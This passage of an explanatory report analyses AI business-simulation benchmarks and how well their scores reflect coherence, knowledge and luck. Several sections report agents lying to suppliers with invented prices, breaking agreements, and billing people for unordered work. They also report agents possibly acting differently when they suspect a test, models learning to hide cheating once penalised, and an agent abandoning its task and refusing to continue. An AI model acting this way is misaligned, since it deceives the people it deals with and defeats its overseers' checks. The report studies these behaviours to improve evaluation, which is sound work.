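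None of this shows how much a particular model gains by lying. To measure that, evaluators would have to run the model with its usual instructions and again with an added instruction to be truthful, and check that it complied. With GPT-6 Sol, detecting a 20% difference would take 36 runs with each set of instructions and cost about $7,500 in total.

### The instruction to maximize the balance

Andon Labs tells each agent that it will be judged "solely on your bank account balance". Opus 4.6 also had instructions to do whatever it took. A defender of the models could say that they followed their instructions. Bluffing in a board game about trade doesn't make a player a bad person, and a score that counts only money encourages bluffing.

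This defence is partly right, and it is a good reason not to treat the results as typical of how the models behave with ordinary instructions. But it can't be the whole explanation, because Astra and GPT-5.5 had the same goal and didn't lie to suppliers. Real companies also tell managers to maximize profit without wanting them to commit fraud. An agent that needs a written ban on every kind of dishonesty would be risky to employ, since nobody can list them all.

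Opus 5.5 invented prices but didn't join cartels, so it apparently considered lying to a supplier acceptable and price-fixing forbidden. The instruction doesn't explain these choices either, because a model that took the goal as permission for anything would presumably have done both.

### Whether the agents think it is real

Radio Royal reports that Andon's researchers attributed Opus 4.6's behaviour both to its instructions and to the model having probably worked out that it was in a simulation. Henry Shevlin, an AI ethicist at the University of Cambridge, said of the same results that models now have "a pretty good grasp" of their situation, whereas earlier ones often didn't realize they were AIs.

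An agent that knows its supplier isn't a person may think that lying to it harms no one. But an agent that suspects a test may also behave better, because it may expect someone to read its messages. 新智元 asks whether Claude Fable 5.2 was showing its ability or its guesses about the examiner, since it treated customers' complaints as test questions. The same doubt applies to good behaviour, including Astra's.

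TechRepublic notes that Opus 5's conduct in the simulation doesn't prove it would act the same way in a live business. But a model that lies only in simulations is safe only if it can always tell them from reality, and Lukas Petersson of Andon Labs argues that nobody has shown that models can. A model could mistake a strange week in a real shop for a test.

Agents have also misbehaved outside simulations. In the real-money trials by Bottleneck Labs, Qwen 3.8 invoiced 50 people for work they hadn't ordered.

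### When a false statement counts as a lie

Models often misremember prices, so Andon counts a false statement as a lie only if the true figure was in the model's context window at the time, or if the model's reasoning shows that it made the number up deliberately.

By this rule, Grok's claim about $2.45 was a lie because the real price had appeared two steps earlier. If an agent paid $1.35 in March, lost the record and wrote $1.30 in September, Andon would call the wrong price a mistake.

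This is a sensible rule for avoiding false accusations, but it misses some lies. An agent that no longer has the true price may still invent one to win a discount, and only its reasoning would reveal this. Some providers show only a summary of a model's reasoning, or none, so their models may appear more honest than equally dishonest models whose reasoning evaluators can read. The rule also doesn't cover cases where an agent says nothing, so Andon has to report unpaid goods and hidden shipments separately.

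The number of runs also matters. If Astra's clean record comes from six runs, a model with a 39% chance of lying in each run would match it about 5% of the time.

### Removing the reward for cheating

Designers should fix an exploit when they find it and withdraw the scores that depended on it. Correcting a degenerate strategy usually requires changing the scoring rule, such as by rewarding the boat for finishing.

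Rule-based suppliers like those of Fan and colleagues remove most of the reward for inventing quotes. Evaluators could still count the lies, because every attempt appears in the agent's messages. But none of the six measures that E-Commerce Bench reports alongside profit covers the agent's own honesty. Its "fraud avoidance" measure covers how well an agent avoids dishonest suppliers.

Penalties would keep lying possible but make it expensive. Suppose a lie saves an agent $500 over the year and reviewers catch one lie in four. If the agent keeps the savings either way, the fine must exceed $2,000 before lying loses money on average. The final balance would then depend partly on the size of the fine, which the designer would have little basis for choosing.

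Penalties are riskier during training than in a test. In *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior* (2025), Baker, Huizinga and colleagues at OpenAI found that penalizing a model for stating its intention to cheat taught it to hide the intention while it kept cheating. After such training, reviewers might count fewer lies only because they miss more of them.

### Reading the logs and scoring conduct separately

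Any penalty or count depends on someone reviewing the transcripts, and a Vending-Bench 2 run produces 60 to 100 million tokens. Sixty million tokens is about 45 million words, which would take one person 3,000 hours to read.

Another language model can review the messages first. Suppose a run has 5,000 messages, ten of them lies, and the reviewing model catches eight but wrongly flags 1% of the rest. People then have to check about 58 messages instead of 5,000. They would still miss two lies, so a report that no lies were found should include how many known lies the reviewing model caught in a trial.

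Evaluators could publish a conduct score beside the agent's balance instead of combining the two. Andon Labs' *Safety Report August 2025* (2025) already treats capability and misbehaviour as separate categories for the company's real vending machines. With separate scores, a company could rule out dishonest agents first and choose the most profitable of the rest.

Rates are fairer than counts for this purpose. If one agent breaks 11 of 40 agreements and another breaks two of four, the first has the higher count but the lower rate. Bankruptcies also distort counts, since an agent that goes bankrupt in January has little time to refuse refunds.

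A conduct score also depends on the test situation. TechFeed reports that Anthropic had found less deceptive behaviour in Opus 5 than in its other recent models, days before Andon published the broken agreements and false quotes. Both findings can be right, because Anthropic used its standard audit scenarios, while Andon gave the model a year of competition and an incentive to lie.

### Held-out versions of the simulator

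Designers can also keep a second version of the environment private, with different products, demand and suppliers. If an agent averages $20,000 in the public version and $9,000 in an equally difficult private one, its public score probably depends on something specific to the public version, such as a bug or memorized data. In a small-scale example of this, changing the starting conditions in Q\*bert made the bug exploit fail in 22 of 30 runs.

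The private version needs different code as well as different numbers. If both versions accept orders for −100 toys, an agent that exploits this flaw will make money in both. A private market also does little to prevent invented quotes, because an agent can claim that another supplier is cheaper without knowing anything about the suppliers.

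## Separating knowledge, coherence and luck in a score

When an agent tops a business simulation without exploiting a flaw or breaking a rule, readers still have to decide what its score is evidence of. Backlund and Petersson designed Vending-Bench on the premise that every part of the job is simple, so an agent that does badly must have trouble with its length. Epoch AI likewise describes Vending-Bench 2 as a test of reliability over long horizons rather than of single-shot reasoning.

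The argument from a high score to a general ability has three premises:

1. The agent's score really is high.
2. It is high because the agent stayed coherent, not because it knew more or was lucky.
3. An agent that stays coherent in this environment will also do so in other work.

The first premise fails if a few lucky runs or some dishonest deals produced the score. Whether it holds also depends on what readers compare the score with. The second and third premises are harder to check because the final balance does not show why the agent earned it.

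### How agents broke down in Vending-Bench

In the first Vending-Bench tests, failed runs usually began with a small mistake about when a delivery would arrive. The agent told its helper to stock the machine on the morning of the delivery date given in the supplier's confirmation email, but the goods often arrived later that day, so the helper reported an error. The agents treated the error as a crisis, though a person could have waited a few hours and checked again.

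In Claude 3.5 Sonnet's shortest run, the model also believed it would fail after ten days without sales, when the real rule was ten days of unpaid fees. It looked for a support team that didn't exist, then announced it was closing the business. The simulation had no way to close a business, so it kept charging $2 a day. Sonnet mistook the fees for theft, wrote to the FBI's Internet Crime Complaint Center, and refused to keep working, although it still had $476.

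Other models broke down differently. Claude 3.5 Haiku accused a supplier of keeping its money and cut the deadline for repayment from 30 days to one second. Haiku had checked for the goods only once, shortly before they arrived. OpenAI's o3-mini spent about 1,300 messages saying it would move to the next day, but didn't call the tool to do so. Gemini 2.0 Flash declared that its business had failed, but hundreds of messages later it noticed the date on a delivery email, stocked the machine and made some sales.

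These breakdowns started with a gap in knowledge. One more sentence in the instructions, saying that goods may arrive in the afternoon, would probably have prevented most of them. The agents' later actions are better evidence about coherence, because the correct information was in their inboxes or storerooms the whole time.

A run with no sales therefore has two possible causes, and the score doesn't separate them. A high balance is ambiguous too, because an agent that happened to check its storeroom in the evening never had to show that it could recover from a problem.

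### Whether a full memory was to blame

Backlund and Petersson considered whether the agents failed because they had too much text to process. In most tests, a model was given a window of only the latest 30,000 tokens of its history. On average, Claude 3.5 Sonnet kept selling for 51 days after this window filled, while Haiku stopped 24 days before it filled. Across nine models, the correlation between the day the window filled and the day sales stopped was only 0.167. Backlund and Petersson concluded that growing inputs couldn't be the whole explanation.

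However, the low correlation depends on one model, Gemini 2.0 Pro, which stopped selling after 25 days, although its window didn't fill until day 111. Its figures appear to come from a single run. Without it, the correlation among the other eight models is 0.81, so the original figure is weak evidence against a link. The higher correlation doesn't prove that a full window caused the failures, because a model that uses fewer tokens per simulated day will tend to fill its window later and stop selling later.

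Once its window is full, an agent also starts to lose its oldest text. Seven of the nine models stopped selling after their windows filled, which is consistent with forgetting. The best evidence against this explanation is a separate test of GPT-4o mini with windows of 10,000, 30,000 and 60,000 tokens, in which the model did worse with more memory. Forgetting can't have been that model's main problem, though stronger models may differ.

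### Notes and hostile clients in YC-Bench

*YC-Bench* (He, Jain and colleagues, 2026) makes memory much more important. The agent runs a startup for a simulated year with $200,000, eight employees and six possible clients. About a third of the clients are hostile. Once the agent accepts a job from one of them, the work grows to at least three times the advertised amount, so the agent almost always misses the deadline. The harness keeps only the last 20 turns of the transcript, so the agent loses anything older that it didn't write in a notes file.

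Three of the 12 models finished with more than $1 million on average: Claude Opus 4.6, GLM-5 and GPT-5.4. Seven lost money. He et al. call note-taking the strongest predictor of success, and their table of the models' behaviour broadly supports this. The rank correlation between final funds and notes written per 100 turns is about 0.66, compared with 0.32 for how often a model inspected jobs before accepting them. Among the nine models below the top three, though, the correlation with notes is only 0.33.

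Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote notes more often than GLM-5 did but went bankrupt in two of its three runs. On turn 7 of one run, it wrote down a correct formula for judging deadlines and a rule to do one job at a time. On turn 8, it accepted four jobs without inspecting them. He et al. reasonably see this as a gap between reasoning and execution, but they also instructed agents to run several jobs at once when possible, so Sonnet may have followed that instruction over its notes.

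Gemini 3 Flash, by contrast, wrote about two notes per run and repeated the same four commands every turn. It accepted 12 hostile jobs and failed all of them. It still averaged $394,000 and never went bankrupt, so an agent can nearly double its money in this environment with almost no memory.

He and colleagues attribute 47% of bankruptcies to hostile clients that the agent failed to detect. That figure doesn't match the 14 bankrupt runs they list, since no whole number of runs out of 14 comes to 47%, but it may include runs by a simple baseline program. The broader finding that agents fail to detect hostile clients is better supported, because half the models accepted hostile jobs more often than they would have by choosing at random.

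Memory isn't the main cause of this failure, because agents can list every client's past successes and failures with a single command and are instructed to check that list. Most either didn't look or didn't draw the obvious conclusion.

He and colleagues therefore describe coherence as a chain in which the agent notices something, records it, retrieves it and acts on it. Grok 4.20 failed at the last step. It noted correctly that it was running out of money, then, with six days of funds left, took a job from a client whose jobs it had never completed successfully. Gemini 3 Flash failed earlier, at noticing or recording. Both models would get a low mark for coherence, but they would need different improvements.

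### Activity and profit in MerchantBench

*MerchantBench* (Shi, Tao and colleagues, 2026), which comes from a different team than AutoVend, separately measures whether an agent keeps working and how much it earns. The agent runs an online shop that buys each item from a supplier only after a customer orders it. It starts with ¥2,000 and a ¥1,000 deposit, chooses from 98,843 real products, and can act every 12 hours for a simulated year.

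They measure activity over the agent's quietest 30 days, as the share of its 60 chances to act in which it used at least one tool. Each of eight models ran the shop three times in each of two harnesses, ReAct and Hermes. ReAct gives the model little beyond the shop's own tools, while Hermes adds planning, longer-term memory, code execution and reusable procedures.

| Operator | Harness | Final assets (¥ thousand) | Activity in quietest 30 days |
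|---|---|---|---|
| People (average of three) | – | 217.6 | 100% |
| Qwen3.7-Max | Hermes | 59.5 | 22% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Hermes | 52.9 | 66% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | ReAct | 40.9 | 99% |
| Rule-based program | – | 24.5 | 100% |
| Qwen3.7-Max | ReAct | 20.7 | 11% |

Across all 16 combinations of model and harness, the correlation between activity and final assets is only about 0.31. The rule-based program never missed a chance to act, but ten of the 16 combinations earned more. Qwen3.7-Max in Hermes had the highest average even though it passed up more than three-quarters of its chances to act in its quietest month. A reader who saw only its balance would probably have guessed that it worked steadily all year.

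Shi and colleagues call this kind of persistence operational coherence. They distinguish it from strategic coherence, which means continuing to pursue the goal and changing plans when the evidence calls for it. In one run, Kimi K2.6 decided on day 104 that its shop couldn't recover. It did nothing at 355 of its remaining 523 chances to act, although it could still have changed its products and prices.

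Claude Opus 4.8, by contrast, wrongly concluded that removing weak products would send more customers to the others, and it cut its range from 47 products to three over nine months. Demand for each product is independent in this simulator, so the plan only reduced sales. Opus remembered its plan and carried it out consistently, but it didn't know how demand worked, so better coherence alone would have made it follow the wrong plan more closely.

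The harness also changed the ranking. Average final assets were 53% higher with Hermes, but the change ranged from a 4% drop for Kimi K2.6 to a 188% gain for Qwen3.7-Max, which moved from sixth place to first. Qwen3.7-Max's three Hermes runs varied so much that its lead over GPT-5.6 Sol could easily be luck. Even so, the uneven gains suggest that the final balance depends on the harness as well as the model.

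The three people had never run an online shop, yet they earned 3.7 times as much as the best agent. Some problem affected 12.5% of their orders, compared with 9.2% for GPT-5.6 Sol in Hermes, so they weren't unusually careful. But they handled about three times as many orders as Sol, and by December they had moved to products in high demand that month. Language models surely know that hot-water bottles sell in winter, so the agents' weaker response to the seasons was probably a failure to use that knowledge. The comparison isn't exact, because the people worked through a visual dashboard over five days.

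### Six other measures in E-Commerce Bench

Fan and colleagues record six measures of each run besides the agent's final assets. The table's last column gives the rank correlation between each measure and final assets across the 18 models, calculated from the published averages. A positive number means that models that did better on the measure earned more.

| Aspect | What it measures | Best model | GPT-5.6 Sol's rank | Correlation with final assets |
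|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bargaining | Share of the possible discount won | Claude Opus 4.7 | 7th | 0.68 |
| Fraud avoidance | Share of spending that reaches frauds | Claude Opus 4.7 | 16th | 0.40 |
| Solvency | Largest fall in assets, relative to the peak | GLM 5.2 (high) | 9th | 0.54 |
| Efficiency | Profit per tool call | Claude Fable 5 | 2nd | 0.98 |
| Execution | Extra returns caused by the agent's prices | Qwen3.7-Max | 17th | 0.28 |
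| Learning | Overpayment on repeat orders | Qwen3.8-Max-Preview | 4th | 0.30 |

The figure for efficiency is bound to be high because profit is part of the measure. With 18 models, any correlation below about 0.47 could easily be due to chance.

GPT-5.6 Sol earned the most even though it sent 18.5% of its spending to fraudulent suppliers, while Claude Opus 4.7 sent them 0.12% and finished eighth. Losses from fraud are limited because the inflated prices stay within the range that honest suppliers might quote, and suppliers that deliver less than was ordered still send at least 60% of the goods.

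Learning is the measure closest to long-term coherence, because an agent has to remember what it paid last time. Suppose an agent buys the same item three times from one supplier, for ¥120, ¥130 and then ¥125. Compared with the best price so far, it overpays by ¥10 and then ¥5, an average of ¥7.50. If the same prices came in random order, the average would be ¥4.17, counting any repeat purchase below the best price so far as zero overpayment. Dividing ¥7.50 by ¥4.17 gives a ratio of 1.8. A ratio of 1 means the order of the prices looks random, and a lower ratio means the agent has been pushing the price down.

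Only Qwen3.8-Max-Preview (0.83) and Gemini 3.5 Flash (0.92) scored below 1. The other 16 models showed no clear sign of bargaining better with experience, and most paid more on repeat orders than random ordering would predict.

Fan and colleagues offer three possible reasons, which their data can't separate. The harness may have deleted the old price, the agent may not have written it down, or the agent may have had it and not reasoned from it. The agent could also have had a sensible reason, since a message to a supplier takes 30 minutes of a 600-minute day, and an agent with four busy stores may have better uses for the time than saving a few yuan.

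Some kinds of forgetting also have little effect on the score. About a third of the agents' catalogue and supplier searches repeated one they had already made in the same run. These repeats took an average of 83 of the year's 219,000 simulated minutes, so an agent that remembered all its research would have gained almost nothing.

### Experiments that would separate the causes

Evaluators can test for missing knowledge by supplying it. They could tell models when deliveries arrive in Vending-Bench, or that each product's demand is independent in MerchantBench. If a model's score rises sharply, missing knowledge was holding down its earlier score. In YC-Bench, evaluators could give every model the same notes, including the names of the hostile clients. If a model still accepted those clients' jobs, its problem would be acting on notes rather than writing them.

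The opposite test removes the advantage of memorized knowledge. Fan and colleagues gave the promotions in their calendar invented names, since a model that recognized China's largest shopping festival could set prices from memory. Changing a rule, such as a recipe in Minecraft, is a stronger test than changing a name. E-Commerce Bench already has one unusual rule, which is that pricing below the usual level reduces sales in some categories. An agent that has learned from ordinary economics that lower prices attract buyers would have to notice that its discounts weren't working.

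Shorter runs can show how much the length of a run matters. An agent that beats its rivals by the same proportion over 30 days as over a year may simply be better at daily decisions. The short run must still be long enough for agents to receive money from their sales. In E-Commerce Bench, the first money can take more than two weeks to arrive, so a ten-day run would mostly measure which agent spent least.

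Starting every agent from a saved state on day 180, with the same cash, stock, orders and notes, removes the effects of early luck. It also lets evaluators add a specific problem that every agent has to recover from, such as a late delivery or an unreliable supplier. In ordinary runs, the most successful agents may never face such a problem.

Running each model in at least two harnesses shows whether a ranking depends on the software around the model. All of these comparisons need repeated runs and several seeds.

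### A two-by-two example

Suppose evaluators want to know why an agent earns little in a simulated shop. They run the agent for 30 or 360 days, with or without a guide that gives the delivery times and the best price for each product. Every run starts with the same stocked shop, and the owner withdraws the profit each day so that the shop's growth doesn't distort the comparison. The figures are invented averages of daily profit.

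| | 30 days | 360 days |
|---|---|---|
| No guide | $20 | $10 |
| Guide supplied | $32 | $28 |

The guide adds $12 a day in the short runs and $18 in the long ones. Lengthening the run costs $10 a day without the guide but only $4 with it.

The bottom row suggests that $6 of the $10 drop in the top row came from missing knowledge that did more damage over time, as when Opus 4.8 kept removing products for months. The other $4 is a better estimate of the profit lost to length alone. An evaluator who ran only the top row would see profit fall by half and might attribute the whole drop to poor coherence.

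Even this reading needs a check, because a guide that stays in the prompt all year also works as a memory aid. Evaluators could show the agent the guide only once, on the first day, and require it to take its own notes. If daily profit over 360 days then fell from $28 to $20, a good part of the guide's benefit would have come from the agent not having to remember it.

Luck affects some of these conclusions more than others. If each of the four averages has a standard error of $3, the guide's average benefit of $15 also has a standard error of $3, so the benefit is clearly real. The $6 difference between $10 and $4 combines all four averages and has a standard error of $6, so the true difference could easily be zero. Halving that error takes four times as many runs, so an evaluator who began with five runs of each kind would need 20 of each, or 80 in total.

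### When rankings reverse

Models that lead on one test can trail on another, which suggests that a high score may not show a general ability. In early September 2026, Claude Fable 5.1 shared first place with GPT-6 Astra on the general Intelligence Index of Artificial Analysis, a company that compares AI models. In Vending-Bench 2, however, Andon Labs reports $5,422 for Fable 5.1, about a third of Astra's result and less than half of Claude Opus 5's $11,182.

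The contrast between short questions and long projects doesn't fully explain the difference. Vals AI's *Claude Fable 5.1* (2026) ranks the model first on the RSI Index, a set of five tasks in which models carry out AI research and development on their own. It scored 35.03%, against 32.10% for Opus 5, and led on four of the five tasks. Yet it made less than half as much money as Opus 5 from a vending machine.

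Chance alone could explain why Opus 5 made $1,947 more than the newer Opus 5.5. The leaderboard gives a ± figure of $2,094 beside Opus 5's average. If Opus 5.5's results vary as much, the gap is less than two standard errors, whether that figure is a standard error or a standard deviation. Luck probably isn't the whole reason Fable 5.1 made $5,760 less than Opus 5. That gap is 1.9 standard errors if the ± figure is a standard error and 4.8 if it is a standard deviation.

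Conduct could also affect the score. TechRepublic points out that Opus 5 invented competing bids while reaching a record balance. But even if Fable 5.1 was more honest, honesty doesn't have to halve an agent's profit, because Astra earned more than either model and Andon found no lies by it.

A model may also work better with one harness than another. Simon Willison, a software developer who writes about AI, reports that Astra scored 62.7% on the interactive puzzles of ARC-AGI-3 with the benchmark's default harness and 99.9% with one designed by OpenAI. OpenAI's harness keeps the model's reasoning from one request to the next and condenses long conversations. If Vending-Bench 2's harness discards something that Fable 5.1 relies on, the model's score could be thousands of dollars lower even if it is no worse at running the business.

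General scores can also include work done by other models. When Fable 5.1 refused a task, Vals AI passed it to Opus 5 or Opus 4.8. The resulting score on Terminal-Bench 2.1, a test of command-line work, was 85.0%. It would be 79.0% if the refused tasks counted as failures.

Finally, Fable 5.1 may really be worse at part of the job. Its successor, Fable 5.2, bargained weakly in Vending-Bench 2 and paid far too much for its stock, so the older model may have had the same weakness. Yet Fable 5 was the third-best bargainer of the 18 models in E-Commerce Bench. Even a skill as narrow as bargaining may not carry over reliably from rule-based suppliers to suppliers played by a language model, though the comparison is only suggestive because it involves different versions of Fable.

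Evaluators could test this by giving Fable 5.1 and Opus 5 the same fixed wholesale prices in Vending-Bench 2. If Fable 5.1 then earned about as much as Opus 5, its purchasing would explain the gap. If it still earned half as much, evaluators could next give both models a different harness.
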